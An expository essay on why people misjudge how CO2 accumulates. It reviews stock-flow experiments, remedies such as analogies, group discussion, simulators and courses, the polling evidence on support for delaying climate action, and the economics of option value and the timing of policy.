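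People's explanations also varied with their answers. Among those who had emissions rise and then level off, 59% described the correlation heuristic and 32% misapplied mass balance. Among those who had emissions fall, but not far enough, 57% misapplied mass balance and 10% used the correlation heuristic. Across the whole sample, 17% tried ratios or other calculations, and 16% chose the path that seemed most realistic. Evidently, a fair number of people thought hard about the problem and still got it wrong.

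Sterner and colleagues found a similar mixture among their online students. The correlation heuristic appeared in 26% of explanations. In another 7.5%, students wrote that CO2 stabilises if the gap between emissions and uptake is constant. In a further 7.5%, they made the opposite error, arguing that emissions must fall below uptake to make up for past excesses. In 17%, they wrote about population growth, deforestation or what governments ought to do instead of answering the question, perhaps because their knowledge of the subject distracted them from the arithmetic.

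### Knowing the rule without using it

Cronin and colleagues conclude that many educated people do not understand accumulation. Sterner and colleagues think that most understand it but fail to notice when they need it. They distinguish between knowing what a rule is, how to apply it, and when it applies, and argue that the climate stabilization task tests all three at once.

Their evidence is that only 21% chose the right graph, while 54% correctly answered a direct question about CO2 and 70% correctly answered one about a bathtub. The comparison is fairly good because each person answered the graph question and one direct question, randomly assigned to be about either CO2 or the bathtub.

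Guessing inflates these figures somewhat. Each direct question had four possible answers besides "I don't know", so a guesser would be right a quarter of the time. If everyone who didn't know the rule guessed, about 39% knew it for CO2 and 60% for the bath. The graph question also had four answers, but its 21% is below the 25% that guessing would produce, because one wrong graph drew so many people. Even after correcting for guessing, many more people know the rule than use it.

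Hämäläinen, Luoma and Saarinen go further in *On the importance of behavioral operational research* and blame the department store task itself. They argue that its questions about entering and leaving lead people to look for peaks, which are conspicuous in its jagged lines. They also say that the "can't be determined" box suggests the problem may have no solution, and that the task never asks the obvious question of when the number of people in the store was rising or falling.

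They asked that question in class at the Helsinki University of Technology, and removed the box and the questions about peaks. Of the 63 students who saw the original jagged graph, 89% could say when the store was filling and emptying. After that, 90% correctly identified when it was fullest and 76% when it was emptiest, compared with 50% and 34% of students who took the original version in other classes. A smoother graph produced much the same scores, so the questions seem to have mattered more than the drawing.

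The 90% should be treated with some caution, because everyone in that class had the new version, leaving no comparison group. The largest of the Finnish experiments had one and found a much smaller improvement. It split the question about filling and emptying into two, and 113 students then scored 58% on the fullest moment and 48% on the emptiest. The new version may also make the later question easier, since anyone who has just written that the store filled until minute 13 and then emptied has already found the fullest moment. The experiment shows that engineering students can apply mass balance when someone points them to it, which is also what Sterner and colleagues claim.

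Studies of verbal problems have found similar results. *Stock-flow failure can be explained by the task design*, a conference paper on 277 people aged 18 to 75, found that about 80% solved stock-flow problems put purely in words. Telling people how much was in the stock at the start also reduced errors. Fischer, Degen and Funke reported similarly high scores in 2015. In *How we conceptualize climate change*, Stocker and Funke offer an explanation based on force dynamics, a theory of how people picture things pushing against and resisting one another. They argue that a verbal description shows the opposition between inflow and outflow, which a graph with axes hides.

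Putting a problem into words isn't enough to help, though. The MIT students who read the store's figures in sentences scored 47% and 42%, no better than those who saw graphs. Their text listed how many people entered and left in each of twelve minutes, so it was essentially a table written as sentences. Sterner and colleagues suspect that people do well on some verbal problems because of what those problems ask, and their results support this.

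Showing a flow as a small stock that arrives in each unit of time also improved answers in *Does Modification of Representation Format Affect Stock–Flow Thinking?*, perhaps because it makes a rate harder to mistake for a total. In *Does Analytical Thinking Improve Understanding of Accumulation?*, an experiment with 400 people, participants were more likely to solve the department store task if they had answered an analytical question just before it. This suggests that people have some grasp of accumulation, since the question only put them in a careful frame of mind.

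The choice of format also matters outside puzzles. Spiller (2019) argues that people can draw different conclusions from the same data depending on whether they see a stock or a flow, and gives the example of American jobs from 2015 to 2017. If a country is still adding jobs but adding fewer each month, its economy can look strong on a chart of total jobs and weak on a chart of monthly gains. Newspapers can likewise report CO2 emissions, which have almost levelled off, or CO2 in the air, which is still rising.

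Neither account explains everything. The Finnish students could hardly have reached 90% without teaching if people simply lacked the rule. But a reminder should have fixed the problem if people had the rule and only needed prompting, and it didn't. Sterner and colleagues asked some participants directly about CO2. These participants scored 26% on the graph question beforehand, 54% on the direct question, and 24% when they returned to the graph question immediately afterwards. Many had just picked the correct rule from a list and still did not use it on the problem it described.

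People probably differ in what they are missing. Nearly half of the George Mason students could not keep a running total of five people a minute, and they needed to be taught how to do it rather than given a hint. Most engineering students know the rule but don't think of it when a graph suggests an easier answer. Others fall between these groups and can recognise the rule but not use it. The low scores on unprompted tasks are more relevant to climate policy, because a news report that emissions have stopped growing doesn't usually prompt readers to compare emissions with removal.

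### Analogies with baths and debts

The obvious remedy, explaining accumulation with a bathtub, produced only small gains when Sterner and colleagues tested it. They had 63 participants read a short illustrated explanation of CO2 as water in a bath, which contained everything needed for the graph question. The share who answered that question correctly rose from 22% to 30%, a gain of about five people, which could easily be chance. Another 77 participants answered a question about a bath instead, and their share rose from 17% to 29%. Sterner and colleagues take the difference as a sign that active learning works better than reading. That may be true in general, but gains of 8 and 12 points in groups this small are too close to support it.

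Bathtub analogies have worked slightly better in other research. *Causal knowledge promotes behavioral self-regulation* (Sewell, Rayner and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment by Guy and co-authors in which a bathtub analogy reduced how far people overestimated the emissions that would stabilise CO2. The benefit depended on people's education and on whether they also saw graphs of the flows.

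Framing an accumulation problem in terms of debt helps people more than framing it in terms of water, at least while the problem stays about debt. In *Managing our Debt*, Newell, Kary and colleagues (2013) turned the climate stabilization task into a story about someone who earns 40 dollars a week and whose spending has climbed to 90. Students set the spending for each remaining week so that the debt, which bears no interest, would level off at 950 dollars in week 21. The correct answer brings spending down to 40. Of 25 students, 13 had spending and earnings meet at the end. When the same curves were labelled as CO2, only 2 of 25 had emissions and absorption meet.

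Newell and colleagues also tested whether an analogy with money helps people solve the CO2 version. They gave it to another 25 students, with on-screen notes inviting them to think of emissions as spending and absorption as earnings, and 7 got it right. The analogy helped, but about three-quarters still failed. The researchers tested the groups one after another over four months rather than assigning students at random, though all were psychology students at the same university.

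*A Bayesian latent mixture model approach to assessing performance in stock-flow reasoning*, by Kary, Hawkins and colleagues (2017), combined these students with others for a total of 202. A statistical model classified each person's ten answers as forming a rising line, a falling line or something else, so no researcher had to judge by eye which drawings showed the correlation heuristic. There was overwhelming evidence that rising lines were much less dominant when the problem was about debt, and good but much weaker evidence that the debt analogy helped with CO2.

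A falling line is only roughly right, since spending can fall without ever reaching earnings. People may also draw one for a bad reason. Kary and colleagues point to later work by Newell's group suggesting that some participants simply reason that debt is bad, so spending should fall. That rule happens to give the right direction for debt. It could easily give the wrong one for savings, which follow the same arithmetic but which people like to see grow. In the same later work, the debt analogy did not help with CO2 at all. Participants there gave only the final year's emissions, so they had one chance to think of the analogy, while the earlier students had ten.

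A campaigner may be satisfied if people conclude that emissions must come down, but a dislike of debt does little to improve how people think about stocks in general.

### Talking it over

The largest quick improvement came from letting people argue over their answers. Xie and colleagues had participants answer the climate stabilization task alone, then put some of them into anonymous online chatrooms for ten minutes, in pairs or groups of four. Participants in the chatrooms could read one another's answers and reasons, and had to agree on a single answer. Others spent the ten minutes reconsidering alone.

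Among the 80 people who went into groups of four, 41% had been right at first, and 75% of the 20 groups then agreed on the right answer. Comparing group decisions with individual ones slightly overstates the improvement. When the researchers afterwards asked each member what he or she would have chosen, 61% were right. This 20-point gain is the better measure of what people learned, and it is still larger than the gain from a bathtub analogy.

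Working together, pairs went from 52.5% to 65%, but the gain was not reliable, and their members' individual answers afterwards were no better than before. People who reflected alone didn't improve either. They were told to question their assumptions, but 80% typed nothing in the ten minutes.

Of the 20 pairs and 20 groups of four, 15 of each included someone who knew the answer, so a better chance of including such a person can't fully explain why the groups did better. Two groups reached the right answer when none of their members had started with it. Groups aired more ideas, averaging 2.3 lines of reasoning per discussion compared with 1.15 in pairs, and members corrected one another. But with only 20 pairs, the study could have missed a real benefit to pairs. Reading other people's reasons may also have helped without any discussion, a possibility Xie and colleagues acknowledge.

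Discussion suits this problem because the answer can be proved. Once someone explains that CO2 rises while emissions exceed absorption, the others can check the reasoning themselves. When nobody can demonstrate the answer, a confident person with a bad argument might be just as persuasive. The final answers also came minutes after the discussion and concerned the same four graphs, so they don't show whether the members would remember the lesson a month later or apply it to a different stock.

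### Simulators and courses

Simulators let people set the flows and watch the stock change. According to Sewell and colleagues, Moxnes and Saysel found that people controlled CO2 better when they could see the effect of each decade's emissions before choosing the next decade's than when they planned the whole century in advance. In a study by Dutt and Gonzalez, people who first practiced adjusting emissions and removal in a simulation did better on the climate stabilization task than people who had not practiced. The practice therefore helped on a different task, although both tasks were about CO2.

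Dutt and Gonzalez also found that people kept CO2 under better control when feedback came more often and the simulated climate responded faster. A simulator fits a century into a few minutes, which explains why people can learn from it what they don't learn from experience of the real climate. But the same speed could make them overestimate how quickly they can correct an error.

Practice alone is not always enough. In Sewell and colleagues' own experiment, players tried to double the size of an economy by setting a growth target each year. Growth produced emissions, which accumulated and caused warming that later reduced growth. High targets worked well at first but then ruined the economy, sometimes so badly that no target could restore growth. Every player made more than two hundred decisions and saw the results after each one. Those who had also received an explanation of how growth,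 CO2 and warming affect one another came close to the best possible play and avoided dangerous warming. Repeated feedback was a poor substitute because the damage came long after the choices that caused it.

C-ROADS, a simulator that the non-profit Climate Interactive and MIT developed for negotiators and classrooms, offers similar practice on a much more complete model. Users choose emissions for groups of countries and immediately see the resulting CO2 and temperature. The experiments with simpler simulators give some reason to expect C-ROADS to help, but they don't measure how much its users learn or how long they remember it.

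A proper course is the remedy most likely to help people with a new problem. In *Does Formal System Dynamics Training Improve People's Understanding of Accumulation?*, Sterman tested MIT graduate students who had taken an introduction to system dynamics, the study of stocks, flows and feedback. They did much better and used the correlation heuristic less, although a minority still relied on it. Phuah (2010) reports that 25% answered incorrectly after this half-semester course, compared with 46% who drew the stock incorrectly in the study by Cronin and colleagues. These were different students, so the size of the gain is approximate. But the course taught a general method over several weeks, and students could apply it to a particular problem without being reminded of the rule.

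Courses don't always do this, and they can evidently help people with one stock problem but not another. Phuah also reports results from another course, after which scores on the department store task rose from 38% to 60% for the fullest moment and from 27% to 45% for the emptiest. But the average score on a manufacturing problem fell from 81% to 73%. Asked what would happen to CO2 if all emissions stopped, 71% of students were right before the course and 76% after, a negligible difference, and their answers on temperature got worse.

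## Whether the error explains support for delay

Teaching people about accumulation would change climate policy only if the error affects what they want governments to do. Sterman and Booth Sweeney evidently thought it did, since they called their 2007 study *Understanding public complacency about climate change*. They argued that a person who relies on the correlation heuristic expects CO2 to level off when emissions do, and so thinks a modest cut is enough. If a modest cut works at once, it seems sensible to wait for clear evidence of harm and make the cut then.

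Sterman (2011) argues in *Communicating Climate Change Risks in a Skeptical World* that people also routinely underestimate how long each step takes, from passing laws and cutting emissions to the resulting changes in CO2, temperature, ice and crops, and so think they can safely wait. A person could get the mass balance right and still make this mistake.

The 2007 experiment measured how students reasoned about emissions and removal, but not what they thought governments should do. Sterman and Booth Sweeney inferred a link between the mistake and support for delay because both were common.

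### What the polls asked

The evidence that people supported delay came from polls in which respondents chose which of three statements was closest to their view. In the Australian version, the wait-and-see statement is that we should not take any steps "that would have economic costs" until "we are sure that global warming is really a problem". The go-slow statement is that the problem needs attention, but "its effects will be gradual", so we can respond with steps "that are low in cost". The third statement is that global warming is "a serious and pressing problem" and we should act now, "even if this involves significant costs".

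Around 2000, nearly 60% of Americans chose one of the two statements that favour delay, but most of them did not dismiss the problem. Moxnes and Saysel describe a US poll from 2000 in which almost three-quarters of the public accepted that global warming was real and serious, and rejected the argument that action would cost too much. They disagreed about whether to take expensive steps at once or cheap ones gradually.

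Newer polls show no steady trend. The Australian figures below come from *Climate change* (2026), part of a yearly poll by the Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney.

| Australia | Act now | Go slow | Wait until sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 68% | 24% | 7% |
| 2012 | 36% | 45% | 18% |
| 2019 | 61% | 28% | 10% |
| 2026 | 49% | 35% | 16% |

The Lowy Institute changed its survey method during this period, so distant years are only roughly comparable, but the swings are large. Support for acting now fell by almost half in six years and had recovered most of the loss by 2019. Australians' understanding of stocks and flows is very unlikely to have worsened and then recovered in the same way. Stock-flow failure might keep support lower than it would otherwise be, but it can't explain why support rises and falls.

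Americans' answers to almost the same question have also changed. According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Despite Trump Withdrawal Americans Back Paris Climate Agreement*, 43% wanted immediate action in 2006. That share fell 14 points by 2010, rose to 51% in 2019, and returned to 43% in 2024. An earlier report by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs (2015) found that the go-slow share was 42% in 2010 and 36% in 2015.

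These answers are a poor measure of the error because each statement combines several opinions. A person might choose go-slow because they misunderstand accumulation, dislike expensive policies, or both. Many effects of warming are gradual, so agreeing with that part of the statement doesn't indicate confusion. The wait-and-see statement is mostly about whether the problem exists, and someone who picks it may have no view on how fast CO2 would respond to a cut.

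### Two studies that measured both

Sterner and colleagues asked their online students a cleaner question, with no mention of cost or doubt in the wait-and-see option. That option was to reduce emissions in the future, in response to climate impacts "as they actually occur", and the go-slow option was moderate action today. The students answered before the course began. Of the 167 who answered, 93% wanted strong action, which left too few others for the researchers to test whether the error correlated with support for delay.

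The result does rule out the simplest version of the claim, because it shows that people can misjudge accumulation and still want large cuts immediately. About 155 people wanted strong action, but only about 45 of all 214 participants chose the right graph at the first attempt, so at least 110 of those who wanted strong action chose wrongly or said they didn't know. Similarly, the arts students Moxnes and Saysel tested in Bergen averaged 0.90 on a 0-to-1 scale of concern about CO2 emissions, higher than either of the other groups, yet they overshot the target badly.

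Xie and colleagues asked participants to choose among short versions of the three poll statements before and after the climate stabilization task. Beforehand, about 69% chose to act now, 31% chose to go slow, and nobody chose wait-and-see. The researchers then tested whether success on the task predicted the later policy answers, and got a p-value of .066. If the two were unrelated, a pattern at least this strong would appear by chance about 7% of the time. The result is not significant by the usual 5% standard, but it does not show that there is no link.

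The study was likely to detect only a large effect. Suppose half of the 141 participants had the right answer, half had the wrong one, and about 80% overall wanted to act now. The study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the two halves only if support for acting now differed by about 19 percentage points or more. A smaller difference could still matter a great deal in an election.

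By the end of the session, the share who wanted to act now had risen from 69% to 81%, or by roughly 17 people. Support rose in every condition, including among people who reflected alone, whose scores did not improve, so a better understanding of CO2 may not explain the increase. An hour spent thinking about climate change may have raised support, or participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear. Every group did the climate task, so the study can't separate these possibilities.

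Another result from Xie and colleagues suggests a possible link between the error and support for delay. Support for regulating CO2 as a pollutant was one of only three characteristics that predicted who would choose the right graph at first. However, they tested many characteristics, and one or two could easily have seemed predictive by chance.

Both samples contained too few people who wanted to wait. A broader sample would help, but a correlation in it could still mislead, because people who already want action may read more about the climate and so learn how CO2 accumulates. The absence of a correlation could mislead too. If almost everyone misjudges accumulation, the error can't explain why one person favours delay and another doesn't, but it might still make both of them more willing to wait than they would otherwise be.

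Research on general climate knowledge suggests that any effect of the error on support for delay is modest. Sterner and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Guy and co-authors, in which people who understood climate science better were more likely to accept that climate change is happening. People who accept this are also more likely to support climate policy, but that relationship is relatively weak. If knowledge affects policy support only through acceptance, the two correlations multiply. If both were 0.3, the correlation between knowledge and policy support would be 0.09.

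That research mostly tests whether people know facts, whereas people who fail stock-flow tasks often know the rule but don't use it. Sterner and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had explicitly tested whether performance on a climate stock-flow task is correlated with policy support, although Dutt and Gonzalez, among others, had suggested that it might be.

### How long people think carbon dioxide lasts

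The false belief that CO2 leaves the air within decades, which Dryden and co-authors found, could also make waiting look safe. If a tonne of CO2 did last twenty years on average, more than 90% of it would be gone after fifty years. Most of the extra CO2 from a decade of delay would then disappear within a lifetime.

This belief and stock-flow failure both lead people to think that CO2 would fall soon after emissions did, but they need different remedies. Someone who has the lifetime wrong needs to learn one fact, which is probably easier than learning to apply a rule unprompted. Some people may be thinking of smog, which clears quickly. Dryden and co-authors asked about both air pollution and CO2, so their questions allow a comparison between the two. The finding concerns only the belief, so we can't tell from it whether people who expect CO2 to clear quickly are more willing to wait.

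### Other reasons for wanting to wait

People have many reasons to favour delay that don't involve a mistake about CO2, and some of those reasons are sound. Explaining support for delay by the mistake leads to different predictions about who will favour delay and what will change their minds than explaining it by these other reasons.

| Explanation | Who should favour delay | What should reduce support for delay |
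|---|---|---|
| Stock-flow failure | People who misjudge accumulation, whatever their party | Learning to compare emissions with removal |
| Belief that CO2 is short-lived | People who expect it to clear within decades | Learning how long it lasts |
| Cost | People who expect to pay, especially in hard times | Cheaper policies, or making others pay |
| Discounting | People who care much less about later harm | Benefits that arrive sooner |
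| Doubt | People unsure that warming is real or caused by humans | Evidence they trust |
| Free riding | People who expect other countries to do little, or to do the work for them | Commitments that other countries keep |
| Political identity | People whose party opposes action | A change of position by party leaders |

Political identity fits the American polls best. In 2024, 73% of Democrats and 13% of Republicans wanted immediate action whatever the cost, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs. Since 2006, the Democratic figure had risen by 20 points and the Republican figure had fallen by 16. The gap between the parties grew from 24 points to 60, while the national figure was the same in 2024 as in 2006.

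Stock-flow failure can produce a gap like that only if it is far more common in one party. If the error alone decided people's views, so that everyone who made it chose delay and everyone else chose action, Republicans would have to fail the task 60 percentage points more often than Democrats. Nothing in the experiments suggests such a difference, and in Australia Xie and colleagues found that climate attitudes did little to predict who would answer correctly. The error might help to explain why about a quarter of Democrats don't choose immediate action, but party loyalty or something correlated with it must account for most of the difference between the parties.

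Support for delay goes partly with doubt about climate change. In 2024, 23% of Republicans did not believe in climate change and another 28% attributed it to natural processes alone. Correct arithmetic about emissions and removal would give these people no reason to cut emissions. A third of Republicans chose the wait-and-see statement, whose wording about being sure fits this doubt. The parties were already divided over the facts in 2010, when 81% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans agreed in a survey cited by Sterman that global warming was happening. He also reports that Americans become about one percentage point more likely to see solid evidence of warming for each 3.5°F (about 2°C) that local temperatures rise above normal.

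Cost better explains the swings over time. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs thinks the 2008 financial crisis probably caused the drop in American support between 2006 and 2010. People also seem to favour policies more when someone else appears to pay. In the same 2024 surveys, 72% of Americans favoured taxing companies that emit greenhouse gases, while 43% would accept "significant costs" for immediate steps. Australians disagree about whether reaching net zero has a net cost. In *Climate change support for action fading over time* (Lyons-Jones 2026), 38% expect it to leave the economy better off, 38% expect it to leave the economy worse off, and 22% expect no difference.

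There is less sign of free riding, at least among Democrats. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) describes a March 2026 Pew Research Center poll of 3,524 adults. In the poll, 69% of Democrats thought the United States and other countries would not do enough about climate change, 18 points more than four years earlier. If people were unwilling to act without others, this growing pessimism should have weakened Democrats' support for action. But 87% of them wanted more federal climate policy, compared with 31% of Republicans.

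Most of the students Moxnes and Saysel tested emitted too much even when there were no other countries to bargain with, so free riding isn't needed to explain the reasoning error either. This result doesn't show how much free riding matters to voters or governments.

Discounting can look much like wait-and-see. Sterman gives the example of people who would rather have two candy bars in 101 days than one in 100 days, but would rather have one today than two tomorrow. Someone with similar preferences about the climate might sincerely support expensive emissions cuts that begin in ten years, then want to postpone them when the time comes. Researchers could test for this by offering survey respondents the same cuts with different starting dates. If respondents discount this way, support should jump when the start moves from this year to some future year, but hardly change when it moves from ten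 years away to eleven.

These explanations may also overlap with the error. Moxnes and Saysel point out that a person who doesn't understand accumulation will be baffled to hear that emissions must fall by around 70% just to hold CO2 steady. Some people will dismiss the figure as extreme. In a poll, they would appear to distrust scientists or object to the cost, even though their reaction began with a misunderstanding. The argument is plausible, but it needs evidence that teaching people about accumulation makes them more likely to accept such figures.

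### A model of misjudged delays

Economists have modelled how people act when they misjudge delays. Their findings are less simple than the natural assumption that a public making this mistake will block useful reforms because it expects results too soon and gives up when none appear. *Misspecified Beliefs about Time Lags* (Li and Pei, 2020) models a person who repeatedly chooses an action and sees an outcome. The outcome depends on what the person did a fixed number of periods ago. The person has that number wrong but otherwise learns from the evidence perfectly well.

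The mistake does no lasting harm to someone who sticks to one action, because that action is credited with its own results. It does harm when the person switches, because the old action's results then appear to come from the new one. Li and Pei prove that, for some true effects and some starting beliefs, the person keeps switching and ends up almost never choosing the best action. With the right belief about the lag, the same person would eventually choose it almost always.

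They then add a government that knows the true lag and wants to introduce a reform, and a public that thinks results are immediate and can veto the reform. If the reform is in the public's interest, the public eventually accepts it, and it remains in force almost all the time. The public's error therefore does not block useful reforms in the long run.

If the reform is against the public's own interest, the error can help the government. Li and Pei have in mind policies that mainly benefit others, such as cutting greenhouse gases for the sake of future generations. Suppose results arrive a year late and the government alternates between the old policy and the reform. The good results of the old policy then arrive in the years of the reform, so the public credits the reform.

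Once the public favours the reform, the government can use it more often, up to three years in four in the simplest version of the model. In the second and third years of the reform, the public sees its real effects and correctly blames it for them. In the other two years, the public credits or blames the wrong policy, which cancels out what it has just learned. If the government keeps the reform in force slightly less than three-quarters of the time, the misleading years outweigh the informative ones and the public can go on supporting the reform.

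The model is only loosely relevant to the atmosphere. Its main results are about long-run averages, so they leave out the harm done while the public is deciding, and with CO2 that harm accumulates. It also assumes that people learn something about the policies from every period's outcome, whereas one year's temperature is very weak evidence of what last year's emission cuts did. The warning about switching seems more useful. The United States left the Paris climate agreement in 2020, rejoined under President Biden, and began to leave again in 2025. With changes that frequent, voters could easily credit or blame one government for the results of another's policies.

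### An experiment that could settle it

A convincing test needs to include people who disagree about climate policy, as Xie and colleagues recommend, and to change some participants' understanding without changing much else. Researchers could recruit from the general public, including many people who favour delay. Participants would first answer separate questions about how soon to act, how much cost to accept, whether humans are causing warming, and how long CO2 lasts. They would also draw both emissions and removal, as some of the MIT students did in 2007.

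The researchers would then randomly assign people to one of three lessons. One group would learn about accumulation through small-group discussions, which have the best record so far among quick methods. Another would learn only how long CO2 lasts in the atmosphere. The third would spend the same time on a climate topic unrelated to either, such as how scientists measure CO2, to control for the effect of thinking about climate. A session with a simulator such as C-ROADS would be less suitable as the accumulation lesson because it also shows users future temperatures and a menu of policies, which could change their views too.

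The groups would have to be much larger than those in the existing studies. If the lesson led 20 in every 100 people to understand accumulation for the first time, and a quarter of those 20 switched from delay to action, support for action would rise by 5 percentage points. Reliably detecting a difference of that size takes about 1,600 people per group. The researchers should also ask about policy again some months later, and include a choice that requires participants to give something up, for example part of their payment to fund emission cuts.

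If the accumulation lesson improved people's drawings but had no more effect on their policy views than the lesson on measurement, stock-flow failure would not be an important cause of support for delay. If stock-flow failure does matter, the accumulation lesson should shift people from wanting to go slow to wanting to act now, whatever their party, and should have much less effect on those who doubt that humans are warming the planet.

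## When waiting is the better choice

Someone who understands how CO2 accumulates and how long it lasts may still prefer to wait ten years before spending money on the problem, when scientists will know more about the harm, and they might be right. This argument doesn't depend on any mistake about stocks, and economists have studied it for over fifty years.

### The value of keeping a choice open

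The argument began as a case for protecting nature. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher (*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*) and, separately, Claude Henry considered land that an owner can preserve or develop. Development is permanent, and nobody yet knows how much people will value the land in its natural state.

Suppose that building on the land earns 15 now and 30 later. Preserved land earns nothing now and will be worth either 80 or 0 later, with equal probability. Building at once earns 45, more than the average of 40 from preserving the land for good. But an owner who waits can keep the land natural if it turns out to be worth 80 and build on it if it turns out to be worth nothing. Waiting therefore earns either 80 or 30, with equal probability, for an average of 55.

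Option value is what someone gains by keeping a choice open until they know more. Here it is 15, the difference between 55 and the 40 that the owner could expect after holding off if they had to fix the later decision in advance. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula, which in simpler notation is:

option value = E[max(P, B)] − max(E[P], E[B])

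P is the later benefit of preserving, B is the later benefit of building, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. The result is never negative, because choosing after seeing the outcome can't do worse on average than choosing before.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed the same idea for business investment. Suppose a factory costs 900 and earns 100 this year, then either 150 or 50 a year forever, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now brings an expected profit of 200. A firm that waits a year will build only if earnings are high, which gives it an even chance of a 750 profit. That chance is worth 341 today, so the firm should wait even though building now is profitable.

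Fisher shows that the land model and the factory model are formally equivalent. In both, waiting has value only because the decision maker learns something in the meantime. The OECD lists three conditions for this kind of option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn.

### Money sunk and damage done

Option value favoured keeping the land natural in one example and counted against spending in the other. Climate policy involves both effects, as Pindyck (2006) explains in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*. A power company that installs equipment to cut pollution can't get the money back if the harm turns out to be small. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores this, which biases it towards acting. It also ignores that nobody can quickly remove accumulated pollution if the harm turns out to be large, which biases it towards waiting.

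How fast the stock drains can decide which effect is stronger. In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) considers a policy that costs $2 billion and ends emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of harm a year. In ten years that figure will change permanently to $10 or $30, with equal probability. The government can act now, or wait ten years and act only if the harm is high.

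| Assumptions | Cost of acting now instead of waiting | Benefit of acting now instead of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of the stock drains each year | $1.33bn | $1.24bn | Wait |
| 1% drains | $1.33bn | $1.49bn | Act |
| 0.5% drains | $1.33bn | $1.66bn | Act |
| 2% drains, later harm is $0 or $40 | $1.33bn | $0.82bn | Wait |
| 2% drains, government can recover 90% of the cost | $0.73bn | $0.82bn | Act |

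Even at 2%, ordinary analysis favours the policy, which brings a net benefit of $0.5 billion compared with never acting, but waiting is slightly better. Halving the drain rate makes acting now the better choice, because each ton emitted during the delay then does harm for longer. Pindyck considers 2% too high for greenhouse gases and puts the consensus at around 0.5%. The 0.5% line applies his formula to that rate and favours acting now by a clear margin. Someone who wrongly believes that CO2 clears within decades could therefore do this analysis correctly and reach the wrong conclusion.

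Greater uncertainty favours waiting, even when it makes the worst case worse. A government that waits will still act if the harm proves high, so waiting saves it the cost of the policy only if the harm proves low. Early action wastes more if the low harm is $0 than if it is $10, and the chance of low harm is the same in both cases.

### What the climate models found

A society that expects to learn more may want to emit less now to avoid lasting damage, or invest less in pollution control to avoid wasting money. Kolstad (1996) analysed these two effects together in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*. According to Pindyck's review, Kolstad found that which effect is stronger depends on how fast greenhouse gases decay compared with how fast pollution-control equipment wears out, and on the expected benefit of cutting emissions.

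Kolstad also analyzed the problem numerically using DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy, with society gradually learning whether warming is a big or small problem. Only the sunk cost of equipment affected the result, so the prospect of learning justified smaller cuts in the near term. Warming was slow enough in the model that people could always correct an early mistake by cutting emissions slightly more later.

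Expecting to learn more about warming can be a reason to cut emissions less now, even when the damage is lasting. Many economists had assumed that lasting damage and the prospect of better information together justify stronger early action, but Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that the standard theorem doesn't settle the matter. Larry Epstein had proved in 1980 that one condition is sufficient for stronger early action and another for weaker early action, and even the simplest model of warming meets neither. In the working-paper version, Ulph and Ulph adapted an empirical climate model and found that, for most of the values they tried, people who expect to learn more should make smaller cuts now, though they should still make some.

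Pindyck reached a similar conclusion in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (1998), where the government can act at any time and never becomes certain about future harm. In his example, 2% of the stock drains each year. If the government knows the harm will stay constant, it should act once the harm reaches $16 per ton. If the harm fluctuates by about 20% a year, it should wait until the harm reaches $32. At a drain rate of 0.5%, the thresholds are $12 and $24, so a government facing fluctuating harm that is currently $20 should still wait. The threshold is higher under uncertainty because acting commits the government to the whole cost of the policy, while waiting a little longer adds only a little more pollution.

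These results depend on strong assumptions. Pindyck treats the entire cost of the policy as sunk, which he concedes may be extreme. If a government repeals a carbon tax, for example, companies stop paying it, although they can't recover what they spent on equipment. In *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, Kolstad found that a temporary carbon tax might be better than a permanent one because it allows more flexibility. A temporary policy can therefore be an alternative to both a permanent policy and no policy.

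The models' results also depend on whether people will later wish they could remove CO2 from the air. Pindyck explains that if costs and benefits rise proportionally, the lasting build-up of CO2 should affect today's decision only if people might one day want emissions below zero. That seemed unlikely in the 1990s, but it seems much less so now that warming is close to the strictest Paris targets.

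The risk of catastrophe can reverse the conclusion. Pindyck describes a model by Harry Clarke and William Reed in which disaster might strike at any time. People should pollute more if pollution doesn't affect the probability of disaster, since restraint won't make it less likely, but they should pollute less if the probability rises steeply with the stock of pollution. Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel studied a disaster that occurs once the stock passes an unknown level, and found that the best policy is very cautious. However, these studies assume a catastrophe instead of estimating its probability from evidence. Pindyck concluded in 2006 that the net effect is "model-specific" and that research had not shown whether to act stringently or go slowly.

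### Where the stock-flow error enters

A small example shows how someone can reason well about option value and still go wrong. Acting now costs 10 and prevents the harm, which has a 30% probability of being serious. Waiting reveals whether it is serious. If it is, people must pay the 10 and also suffer the damage D that has accumulated. If it isn't, waiting costs nothing.

The average cost of waiting is 0.3 × (10 + D). Waiting is better when this is below 10, which means D is below about 23.

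Suppose the stock gains 4 units a year and each unit does damage of 1 if the harm is serious. After ten years, D is 40. Someone who expects the stock to level off soon after its inflow does might imagine the yearly gain shrinking steadily to zero over seven and a half years, which makes D only 15. They put the average cost of waiting at 7.5 and decide to wait. The true average is 15, so waiting costs 5 more on average than acting.

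The mistake affects only D, and the rest of the reasoning is sound. The person has allowed for uncertainty, considered the chance of wasting money, and compared the right averages. Teaching them about option value would not correct the mistake.

The mistake also doesn't always matter. With D at 15, waiting is better when the probability of serious harm is below 40%. With D at 40, it is better only below 20%. The mistake changes the decision only when the probability is between 20% and 40%. Below 20%, the person is right to wait despite getting D wrong, and above 40%, they will act anyway.

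The example also assumes that none of the cost of acting can be recovered. If people could recover 90% of it whenever the harm proved minor, acting now would cost only 3.7 on average. Waiting would then be better only if D were below about 2.3, so even the person who thinks D is 15 would act now.

### When the evidence comes late

When people get the evidence matters as much as the damage per year. At 4 units of damage a year, D reaches the break-even point of 23 in a little under six years. Waiting is correct if people learn the truth after five years, when D is 20 and the average loss from waiting is 9, but wrong if they learn it after ten.

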